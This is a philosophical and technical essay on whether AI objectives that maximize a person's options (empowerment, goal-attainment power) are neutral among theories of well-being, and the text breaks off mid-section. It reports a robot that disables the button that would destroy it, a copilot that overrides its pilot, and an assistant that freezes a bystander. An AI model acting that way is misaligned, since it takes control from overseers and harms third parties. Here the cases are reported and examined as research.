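# Is maximizing what a person can reach neutral among theories of well-being?

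## The question, the theories and the terms

An option-counting objective is an instruction to an AI system to increase the number or range of outcomes that a person can reach. Researchers have proposed such objectives for assistants, meaning robots and programs that work alongside a person, because an assistant often has no good way to find out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the right spot if it knew where that was, or it could move the objects aside so that the person can walk wherever they like. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want to promote well-being with a system that widens the range of possible goals people can attain, without estimating which goals they actually have. The forum essay *Empowerment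 is (almost) All We Need* puts the case most boldly, arguing that a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values because more options help with nearly any final goal.

An assistant could know what someone wants without knowing whether getting it would be good for them, and the technical papers mostly address uncertainty about what people want. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, repeats the familiar worries that people may want things because they are misinformed, and that people in constrained circumstances may adjust their wants to what they can get. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the preferences shift with the context. Instead of relying on preferences, an assistant could promote human flourishing directly, as *Positive Alignment* (2026)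 proposes. But then somebody has to specify which values it promotes, and it is far from obvious whether that should be the developer, the company that deploys it, a community or the user.

An option-counting objective seems to avoid that choice, but whether it does depends on the rival accounts of a good life and on what "more options" means.

### Three theories of well-being

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry ties the concept to what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. It also separates well-being from moral goodness. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but whether it is good for the giver remains an open question. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*,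 sorted the theories into three kinds, and this classification has become standard.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse for a person. Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal pleasure. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users the experiences they value most, such as that of writing a great novel, and keeps them from noticing that none of it is real. If only experience counts, plugging in for life seems good for a person, but Nozick thought it would be a big mistake. Hedonists can weaken this objection by replying that people who care about real novels and real friends probably get more pleasure out of life than people who chase pleasure, which would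 explain why the machine repels us even if hedonism is true.

Desire theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they desire. It easily explains why the machine falls short, since someone who wants to write a novel does not want merely to seem to write one. It also suited economists, who could observe people's choices but not their pleasures. Philosophers quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) call it the dominant view in both philosophy and economics.

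The answer then depends on which desires count. An orphan monk who has trained for the monastery since early childhood may now stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He prefers to stay because he has no conception of the other two lives. If his actual desires count, staying is best for him, yet his life might well go better outside. Informed-desire theories instead ask what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being points out that, on these theories, a person must actually have the desire in order to benefit. If the monk would want the garden once he understood it but does not want it now, giving it to him satisfies none of his desires. Anyone who claims that it still benefits him is relying on a different theory.

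That different theory is objective-list theory, on which certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Lists vary, and some include autonomy, which means running one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Awkwardly, something could then improve your life while leaving you "utterly cold and uninterested", as *AI Wellbeing* puts it. Some philosophers find this elitist. Others soften the theory into a hybrid, on which the listed items do a person good only if the person also enjoys or wants them.

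The theories disagree about a case that John Rawls made famous. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Desire theory, including the informed kind, implies that grass-counting is the best life for her. An objective-list theorist with knowledge and achievement on the list will think that she is wasting herself. A hedonist's answer depends on how the counting feels compared with the mathematics. If it is tedious and she wants it anyway, the hedonist will disagree with her choice.

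The theories often agree about ordinary cases. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both think a pleasant afternoon is good for someone, the hedonist because it is pleasant and the desire theorist because the person wanted it. Any objective meant to be acceptable to all the theories has to rely on agreements like this one.

### Options, and two evenings

An option is an action or outcome open to a person at a given time, and the person's option set is all such options. Economists also call it an "opportunity set" or "menu". A ranking puts option sets in order, but it doesn't need numbers and can leave some pairs of sets unordered. A measure assigns each set a number, which produces a ranking. Political philosophers face the same task when they try to say how free a person is overall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) lists the issues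 they have to settle, starting with how to distinguish, count and weight options.

Suppose an assistant runs someone's household and can arrange one of two evenings. On Evening A, the person can choose among five similar television channels. On Evening B, the person can choose between a choir rehearsal and a carpentry workshop.

A hedonist has to know more about the person before ranking the evenings. After an exhausting day, an hour of any of the channels may be the most pleasant option, which makes Evening A better. Evening B is better for someone who loves singing or feels low after television. A desire theorist may get two answers, because the person may want television tonight and also want, for their life as a whole, to be someone who makes things. Versions of the theory that give priority to desires about one's whole life give the second desire more weight. And if the person has never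 sung with other people, their indifference to the choir may count for no more than the monk's indifference to gardening. An objective-list theorist will probably choose Evening B without asking about the person, because a rehearsal offers company and a workshop offers skill. They will keep that ranking even if the person would be a little bored, whereas a hybrid theory would take the boredom into account.

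The number of channels has hardly mattered so far. A hedonist or a desire theorist cares about what the person gets from the best option, or from the option they would actually pick. These may differ if, say, the person would love the workshop but would go to the choir to please a friend. Some objective-list theorists might value having a choice for its own sake, if autonomy is on their list, but even they would want to know whether five similar channels give a person much autonomy.

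### The argument for neutrality

The case for thinking that an option-counting objective avoids all these disputes has two premises and a conclusion.

(1) Whichever theory of well-being is true, a person with more options can do at least as well as the same person with fewer.

(2) An observer can measure the extent of a person's options without saying which of them are good.

(3) So an assistant can serve a person's well-being without choosing a theory.

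Simple mathematics supports premise (1). Let v(x) be how good option x is for the person according to some theory, and let max v(S) be the value of the best option in the set S. If S contains everything in a smaller set T, then max v(S) ≥ max v(T), because the best option in T is also in S. This is true whether v measures pleasure, satisfied desire or friendship. The argument is tempting because it derives a result that holds on every theory from almost no assumptions.

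The inequality is about what a person *can* do, though, and people do not always take their best option. The monk has three options where he used to have one, but he ends up where he was. Parfit's case of addiction is more troubling. Someone offers you a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. You will always have a free supply, and going without would make you suffer. On the simplest desire theory for whole lives, every satisfied desire makes a life go better, so the drug is a great opportunity. A hedonist sees only a risk. You can refuse the drug, so premise (1) still holds as worded, but the theories disagree about whether you should hope to take the new option.

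The inequality also applies only when one set contains the other. Neither evening contains the other, because A lacks the choir and B lacks the television. To compare them, the assistant needs the measure described in premise (2). But the guarantee behind premise (1) no longer holds, because a set that scores higher without containing the other may lack the other's best option. Assistants often face this situation. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, a robot frees a trapped person by shifting blocks on a grid. Each block it moves lands on a neighbouring square, so the move opens one place to the person and closes another. An assistant that swaps options in this way has to rely on the measure, since the inequality covers only cases where options are added and none are lost.

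The hope behind premise (2) is that the extent of a person's options is a fact about how the world works, like the number of exits from a building. Heitzig and Potham restrict their system to information they call structural: which states are possible, which actions people can take, and how likely each action is to lead to each state. None of this appears to involve a view of the good life. But it is unclear whether anyone can turn this information into a number without deciding which differences between outcomes matter.

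### Three senses of neutrality

Much of the disagreement over premise (2) comes from the word "neutral", which can describe a measure's formula, its results or the reasons for using it.

A measure is neutral in content if its formula mentions no theory of well-being. For example, Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom they call Neutrality, under which a person's power depends only on how attainable the possible goals are, not on which goals they are. If someone loses the ability to learn Greek and gains an equally reliable ability to repaint the fence, and both are on the list of possible goals, their power stays the same.

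A measure is neutral in verdict if its rankings do not favour what one theory of well-being counts as good over what another does. A measure can be neutral in content without being neutral in verdict. For example, a measure might count the different articles a person can buy within a mile of home. Its formula contains shops, goods and a distance, but no theory of well-being. If a developer replaces the hall where the neighbours meet with a department store, everyone's score goes up, because the measure counts the new goods but not the friendships that people made in the hall. The ranking therefore favours pleasures and desires that money can satisfy over friendship, which appears on many objective lists. Nobody has to intend this, since it follows from the decision about what to count. Every measure requires such a decision, including one that treats all the goals on its list alike, because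 somebody has to draw up the list.

A measure is neutral in justification if the holders of every theory of well-being have reason to accept it. This is separate from neutrality in content or verdict. Ranking option sets by tossing a coin is neutral in content and, over many tosses, in verdict, but no one has any reason to adopt it. A measure of how reliably a person can get relief from severe pain is hardly neutral in content, because its formula uses pain, which is part of how hedonists define well-being. Still, a desire theorist can accept it because people in severe pain badly want relief, and an objective-list theorist can accept it because such pain crowds out friendship and thought.

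Conclusion (3) requires neutrality in justification. Premise (2) provides only neutrality in content, so premise (1) has to supply the rest, which it can do safely only where the assistant adds options and removes none. Defenders might instead appeal to respect for people's choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being notes, someone can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and also accept a strict liberal rule against interfering in other people's lives. Such a person could welcome an assistant that gives people more options and leaves the choices to them. But this reason would apply whatever the choices do for people, and (3) is a claim about their well-being.

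## Objectives that tell an AI to widen what a person can reach

Most option-counting objectives derive from empowerment, a measure introduced in 2005 for abstract model organisms. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as a measure of how much an organism can imprint on its environment in a form its own sensors can detect, which amounts to measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". Researchers who work on assistance kept the formula but applied it to the person being assisted.

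### Empowerment in bits

The formula comes from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information that a sender can get through it. Empowerment treats the world as the channel. The person sends by acting, and the message arrives as the state of the world some steps later. In the version that Du and colleagues use, the empowerment of a person in state s is

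E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, S′ is the state at the end, and the maximum runs over every possible way of mixing the actions. I stands for mutual information, which is the amount by which an observer's uncertainty about S′ shrinks on learning what the person did:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and doubling the number of equally likely results adds another.

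If the result of every action is certain, the last term is zero, because an observer who knows the action also knows the outcome. The first term is largest when the person is equally likely to end up in each reachable state. So without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states that the agent's sensors can end up in, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Evening A, with five channels, scores log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, while Evening B, with two activities, scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will therefore arrange the television for both the exhausted person and the keen singer.

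Noise lowers the score. Suppose the remote control is faulty and lands on one of the four wrong channels a quarter of the time. An observer who knows which button the person pressed still has 1.31 bits of uncertainty about what is on the screen, so Evening A's score drops from 2.32 bits to 1.01, almost level with Evening B's. If the remote ignored the buttons and picked a channel at random, the score would be zero, even though all five channels would still turn up, because empowerment counts only outcomes that depend on what the person does.

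Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible actions per step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten steps. Much of the later work is on finding substitutes that need less computation, and some of them measure something different.

The biggest difference is that the formula takes the maximum over every way the person *could* act, whether or not they ever act in the way that achieves it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can bring about two different results. If it used all 100 actions equally often, its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits of information, because it would rarely use the one action that has a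 different effect.

Effective empowerment is the mutual information computed for the way the person actually behaves, without maximizing over the ways they could behave. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. To maximize ordinary empowerment, the hiker climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail down is still open. To maximize effective empowerment, the hiker keeps walking down different trails. The two quantities can also rank the evenings differently. Someone who always watches the same channel has an effective empowerment of zero on Evening A, however many channels there are. If the same person goes to the choir nine times out of ten and to the workshop otherwise, their effective empowerment on Evening B is 0.47 bits, so Evening B ranks higher.

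### From protecting options to adding them

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, was meant to restrain an AI system that already had some other task. It penalizes the system for actions that make states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as doing nothing. This discourages the system from breaking things it cannot repair. But Heitzig and Potham note that such measures assess reachability from the AI system's own point of view, and what the system can reach may differ from what a person can. For example, a robot can still reach a room after locking a person out of it.

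Du and colleagues make the person's empowerment part of the assistant's objective by multiplying it by a weight and adding it to whatever reward the assistant already has. In their example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C increases the person's empowerment, and opening A and D as well adds nothing. So the score already depends on the person's body and on a judgment that two doors lead to the same place.

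In their grid simulation, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the centre. One robot tried to infer the person's goal. When it had a short list of possible goals that included the true one, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when the robot treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the robot put a block on top of the goal and the person waited beside it, which gave the robot no further clues. The empowerment-maximizing robot, which did not know the goal, succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

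For a test with real people, Du and colleagues needed a faster way to estimate empowerment, so they simulated ten random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the final positions. Twenty participants then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained on the empowerment bonus. The copilot could not see the landing site, but its reward during training still depended on landing there, and the bonus had a weight of only 0.001. The experiment therefore supports adding a small empowerment bonus to the reward for a known task, but it does not show that empowerment can replace that reward. When the researchers made the weight too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept landing sites within reach but did not help the pilot land.

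Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues simplified the calculation further in 2022. Their helper maximizes the number of choices open to another agent, which it calculates using only the agent's states, not its actions, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025).

By contrast, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) makes the person's actions central. It uses effective empowerment because an assistant can observe how someone behaves but not how an ideal version of that person would behave. The method learns successor representations, which are numerical summaries of the states that tend to follow a given situation. One summary includes the person's latest action, and another leaves it out. If the first predicts the future better, the action affected what followed, and the assistant receives the gap between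 the two as its reward.

They tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen, using a program that imitated human play instead of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the program and the assistant scored 91 points together. The program scored 69 with a partner that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the program's reward, and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues. The assistant also learned to follow the other player's lead. It waited for the other player to put an onion in one pot and then added another to it, although a different pot was nearly full.

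Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and reward under assumptions about which goals people have, but they recognize where the objective could go wrong. Having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to hinder them from having one for that reason.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI assistant and then spend time fixing the one part that was based on a wrong guess. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure meant to train an assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer has something to decide.

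1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is the state.
2. Ask a language model how probable the rest of the program is, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model sees only the text before the cut, and not the problem that the program is meant to solve.
3. Multiply these probabilities together as the continuation gets longer, and keep the longest stretch whose joint probability stays above a threshold.
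4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch and then stop.

An inequality connects this procedure to empowerment. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the future program cannot exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable text therefore carries almost no information about the future program, and the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. Unpredictable text may carry more. Because the state is the text of the program, a hard-to-predict variable name counts as a decision even if nothing else depends on it.

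The finished programs came from Gemma 3, a language model that had attempted 4,138 contest problems. Gemma also acted as the programmer in the first experiment, where it could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a few tokens of its own. Its success rate on a set of 554 problems was nearly three times as high with the new assistant (an average increase of 192%) as with a baseline trained on stretches of text chosen without regard to predictability.

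The human study had 18 participants. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same underlying model without the added training, and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
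| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The new assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than its rival, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. This works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person, against 21 for the rival. Participants seem to have liked having fewer interruptions. More of them (61%) also found the new assistant's suggestions relevant, but with so few participants that could easily be chance. None of these figures measures what the programmers were able to build.

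In the simulation, a stretch of text counted as obvious only if its joint probability was at least about 80%. In the human study, the threshold was one in sixteen, or about 6%, because people in a pilot had tended to prefer that setting, which let the assistant treat more text as obvious.

Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that notice when a person's next action is predictable and do it for them. This is welcome for boilerplate code. But someone who goes to choir practice every Tuesday is just as predictable, and they go in order to sing. A hedonist would want to know whether the person enjoys an activity before handing it to a machine, and we can't tell that from predictability alone.

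### Counting the goals a person could attain

Empowerment counts states, even if nobody could care about the differences between them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead. They define a goal as a set of states in which the person would have what they were after. Their 2026 paper, which derives the measure more systematically, starts from goal-attainment capability, C(g), which is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they were pursuing it, discounted for delay. C(g) is 1 in any state where the goal already holds and 0 if the process ends before the person reaches it. Otherwise, it is γ times its expected value one step later, where γ is between 0 and 1.

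The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on a list. Leaving delay aside, someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment would be if each goal were a single state.

The exponent ζ controls how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham require it to be greater than 1 and favour 2. Suppose a person can choose between two coins to toss, and each coin leads to one of two outcomes that the other coin cannot produce. The person then has four possible goals and can reach each with probability ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the person has zero bits of power. Their empowerment is 1 bit, because they still control which coin gets tossed. With the faulty remote control, power is higher than empowerment. Each channel has a capability of ¾, so Evening A has 1.49 bits of power, against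 1.01 bits of empowerment. The two measures are equal when outcomes are certain, but either can be higher when chance is involved.

One argument for an exponent of 2 is that it makes the scores for full control and pure chance symmetric. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, the score is log₂ k. If each outcome happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is −log₂ k. This symmetry is elegant, but it is hard to see why a hedonist or a desire theorist should care about it.

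The 2026 paper works out in theory how such a robot would behave in simple situations. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot asks for confirmation once before obeying. It also makes binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better around a predictable machine. It avoids swamping them with choices, since the model of behaviour allows for people who choose imperfectly. In most versions of another example, the robot leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would end its help for good. The guarantee behind premise (1) does not cover this case, in which the robot takes an option away from someone to increase a total.

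These systems may also have to deal with more than one person. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores in a way that protects whoever has least. Under one natural setting, if two people have one bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other's loss of that bit. Assistants that serve a single user have no such built-in protection. Yang and colleagues generated hundreds of small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant, and found that helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27% to 56% of the worlds. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

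A follow-up paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026), compares the two main measures using "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. High power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and empowerment sets an upper limit on it. But high goal revelation doesn't guarantee high power, and high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation.

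Their results show that an assistant that maximizes empowerment may prefer to give someone fine control over things that don't matter to any goal on the list. A lamp with 32 brightness settings, for instance, would add 5 bits to either evening. Goal revelation can be high even when the person never gets what they want. If a remote control's buttons are rewired so that a person who keeps pressing the number they want always gets some other channel, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell exactly which channel they wanted. Only the measure based on attaining goals reflects this failure, because it rates the person's capability of getting each channel as zero. In random simulated environments the three measures tended to rise and fall together, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of them is a safe objective on its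 own.

### What the designers do without, and what they must decide

Each group states fairly precisely what information about the person its method does not need, and each uses something else instead.

| Work | What the method does without | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The person's goals and intentions, and how they choose their actions | The moves open to the person, and simulated futures |
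| Myers and colleagues | The person's reward function, or any assumption that they are optimizing one | The person's actions, which the assistant has to be able to observe |
| Ellis and colleagues | The person's goal, and feedback on suggestions | Examples of finished text, and a language model's estimate of what is predictable |
| Yang and colleagues | The goals of the user and the bystander | Simulated moves by the user, with a bystander who moves at random |
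| Heitzig and Potham | The person's actual goals, which the robot neither knows nor estimates | A list of possible goals, and a model of how people act when they pursue each one |
| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | Which of the possible goals the person has | The same two things |

None of these methods requires finding out what the person wants, but each depends on a designer's decisions about states, goals and behaviour, and those decisions can reverse the ranking of the two evenings.

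What counts as a state depends on what the system records. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) specifies this with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future an agent is trying to control. If the sensor records only where the person is, all five channels lead to the same state, the sofa. Evening A then scores zero and Evening B still scores 1 bit. The score also depends on whether the system records only where the person ends up or everything that happens on the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure empowerment over whole trajectories. By that measure, a person who can change channel every half hour for three hours has 5⁶ possible evenings in front of the television, or 13.9 bits.

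Designers also have to decide which goals count, and how much. Empowerment has no list of goals and effectively counts every distinguishable state equally, while the power formula needs an explicit list. If the list has one entry for each channel and each activity, Evening A scores 2.32 bits and Evening B scores 1, as before. If the entries are "unwind at home", "sing with other people" and "make something", Evening A satisfies one of them and Evening B can satisfy either of two, so A scores zero and B scores 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the score can become distorted when some goals have many more variations than others.

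The remaining decision is how to model the person's behaviour, and the monk is a useful test. When the monastery lets him leave to become a cook or a gardener, his empowerment rises from zero to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but his effective empowerment stays at zero as long as he is certain to remain. The power formula counts gardening to the extent that he could become a gardener if he tried. Someone who holds that only his actual desires matter may accept an effective empowerment of zero, since being allowed to leave gives him nothing he wants. An objective-list theorist who values autonomy will think that this score misses something important.

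## Counting options, and what counts as one option

When the result of every action is certain, empowerment ranks option sets by size. Economists call this the cardinality ranking, in which one option set offers more freedom than another if and only if it has more members. They derived it from assumptions about freedom that seem hard to dispute.

### Three axioms that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank option sets by how much freedom of choice they give. Write S ≽ T if S gives at least as much freedom as T, S ≻ T if it gives more, and S ~ T if they give the same amount. The three axioms are:

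1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A person with a single option has no choice to make, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different options. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if z is in neither S nor T, then S ≽ T if and only if S ∪ {z} ≽ T ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their order unchanged.

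The ranking must also be transitive, so if S ≽ T and T ≽ U, then S ≽ U. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) contains a proof that, for finite sets, only the cardinality ranking meets all these conditions. The two evenings can show how the proof works. Let c₁ to c₅ be the five channels on Evening A.

1. By indifference, {c₁} ~ {choir}. Add c₂ to both, and independence gives {c₁, c₂} ~ {choir, c₂}.
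2. By indifference, {c₂} ~ {workshop}. Add the choir to both, and independence gives {choir, c₂} ~ {choir, workshop}.
3. By transitivity, {c₁, c₂} ~ {choir, workshop}. Two channels therefore give as much freedom as the whole of Evening B.
4. By monotonicity, {c₂, c₃} ≻ {c₂}. Add c₁ to both, and independence gives {c₁, c₂, c₃} ≻ {c₁, c₂}. Three channels therefore give more freedom than Evening B, and the same move brings in c₄ and c₅.

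The general proof does this for sets of any finite size. It swaps members one at a time to show that sets of equal size rank equally, then adds the surplus members of the larger set, and no step depends on what an option is.

Pattanaik and Xu called the rule they had derived "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". According to *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025), one of their examples shows why. If a traveller who can already take a blue car gets the option of a red one, this counts as more freedom by monotonicity. A blue car alone and a train alone give equal freedom, {blue car} ~ {train}, because neither set offers a choice. Adding the red car to both sets gives {blue car, red car} ~ {train, red car} by independence. But most travellers would say that a car and a train give them more of a choice than two cars that differ only in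 colour. The axioms do not take into account how similar two options are, which is why Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking that uses similarity.

Counting is hard to avoid, though. The economist Efe Ok asked what it could mean to make opportunities more equal by transferring some from a person who has more to one who has fewer. On the definitions he considered, only the cardinality ranking can support the idea of such a transfer, a result that Barberà and colleagues call pessimistic.

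### A dreadful option and an excellent one

Amartya Sen objected to the axiom about single options. He imagines wanting to go home from the office when he is allowed only to hop there on one leg, or only to walk. He has one option in each case, so the two cases are equal under the axiom. Sen finds it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he can only hop. A similar argument works against monotonicity, since someone who may already walk home gains no real freedom from permission to hop. Barberà and colleagues quote Sen's general claim that effective freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences".

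The usual reply is that Sen confuses how much freedom a person has with how good that freedom is. A library isn't smaller because its books are dull. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, asks whether a ranking concerns the extent of freedom or its value, and treats Pattanaik and Xu's theorem as being about extent. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, defends this distinction, arguing that better options make a person's freedom more valuable but don't give the person more of it. Cote also points out that people who disagree about how to measure freedom usually disagree about what freedom is. Sen may therefore be using the word in a different sense.

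This reply protects premise (2), that an observer can measure the extent of a person's options without judging them, by separating extent from value. But a defender of an option-counting objective then has to explain why an assistant should increase the extent. One answer is that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that it is valuable as such, whatever it is a freedom to do. Cote accepts this answer but calls it controversial, and a strict hedonist has to reject it, because permission to hop may never make anyone feel better.

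Siding with Sen isn't neutral either. If the person's own preferences determine how much freedom an option gives, the monk has more effective freedom when he may only stay in the monastery than when he may only become a gardener. A desire theorist might accept that, but an objective-list theorist who thinks the monk would have a fuller life as a gardener has no reason to.

### A survey in ten countries

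In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary people make these judgments. In March 2021 they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who both needed a low-risk operation followed by four days in hospital. The men were identical except that their insurance plans gave them different hospitals to choose from. Each hospital had one rating for its staff and one for its comfort, and the researchers told participants that the choice would not affect the men's health.

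For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was best all things considered. Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's answers with those that 23 ranking rules would produce, and assigned the person to the rule that fitted best.

On the freedom question, the pure cardinality ranking, which only counts options, fitted 38% of participants best, and related rules based mainly on size brought the total to 68%. Rules based on the best hospital in each plan fitted 11%, and rules based on what a reasonable person might prefer fitted 3%. The share using size-based rules ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

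Some of the comparisons bear directly on Sen's objection. In one, Mr. Green's only hospital scored 80% on both ratings and Mr. Yellow's only hospital scored 60% on both. 55% of participants said that the men had equal freedom, as the axiom requires, while 42% agreed with Sen that the better hospital gave more. Yet 87% said the plan with the better hospital was the better plan. Many people evidently distinguish the amount of freedom from its quality.

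Similarity made little difference to participants' judgments of freedom. When a plan had two nearly identical hospitals, 73% said that adding a third of the same kind gave more freedom, and 75% said so when the third was clearly different. Most people, it seems, would count a near-duplicate as another option.

Ferreira and colleagues also looked for people who value freedom for its own sake. They counted participants who said that one plan gave more freedom and was better overall, even though they also said the other plan's best hospital was at least as good. Of the participants whose answers made this pattern possible, 85% showed it at least once, and it appeared in 48% of the cases where it could have. Among participants who thought the best hospital was worse in the plan with more freedom, about a third still preferred that plan at least once.

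These answers are good evidence that people do not see extra options only as a way of getting a better one, but weaker evidence for maximizing the count. When participants judged which plan was best overall, size-based rules fitted only 16% of them, while rules based on the best hospital fitted 37%. The plans were for two imaginary men, and none had more than three hospitals. In an earlier laboratory experiment, two of the same researchers found that people choosing for themselves valued a menu at less than its best item, perhaps because they feared making a mistake.

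The survey also settled in advance what an option was, because each hospital had its own letter.

### Splitting one option into many

A count of a person's options is meaningless until someone has decided when two possible actions or outcomes count as two options and when they count as one. This task is called individuation. An assistant faces it because nobody gives it a list of everything the person could do, already divided into separate options.

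Suppose the television on Evening A has ten volume settings. If every combination of channel and volume counts as a separate outcome, the evening has 50 outcomes instead of five, and its score rises from 2.32 bits to log₂ 50, or 5.64, even though the evening itself hasn't changed. Likewise, if the choir's hall has 40 chairs, the workshop has 24 benches and each place counts as a separate outcome, Evening B has 64 outcomes and scores 6 bits, more than Evening A. Heitzig and Potham's power score changes by the same amounts if their list of goals has an entry for each of these outcomes.

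Splitting every option in a set into k versions adds log₂ k bits to the set's score. If the assistant splits both evenings in the same way, for example by thermostat setting, both scores rise equally and the ranking stays the same. But counting each button on the television as an option adds detail to only one evening, and a designer can make either evening rank first by describing it in more detail than the other.

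Measuring freedom as a proportion does not solve the problem. The philosopher Hillel Steiner measures the share of actions on a list that a person is free to take. Someone free to take 5 of 10 actions scores 0.5. If we split each of those five into ten versions and leave the unavailable ones whole, the score rises to 50/55, or about 0.91.

Basteck and Lojkine prove a result that gives counting a better justification, based on ignorance. If an observer knows nothing about a person's preferences and treats every ordering of the outcomes as equally likely, a larger option set is more likely to contain the person's favourite outcome. With five channels and two activities there are seven outcomes, so the chance that the favourite is on Evening A is 5/7. If the five channels are listed as one outcome, television, alongside singing and carpentry, the chance falls to 1/3. It falls because the outcomes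 are listed differently, although the observer has learned nothing new about the person.

In their list, Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same for a person if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they could have. The red car and the blue car therefore count as the same only if nobody could care about colour, and many car buyers do. Someone still has to decide which preferences to treat as possible.

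### How an AI system divides outcomes

In an AI system, the decision about what counts as one option is built into the state representation (the variables the system uses to describe a situation) or the world model (which predicts what follows from an action).

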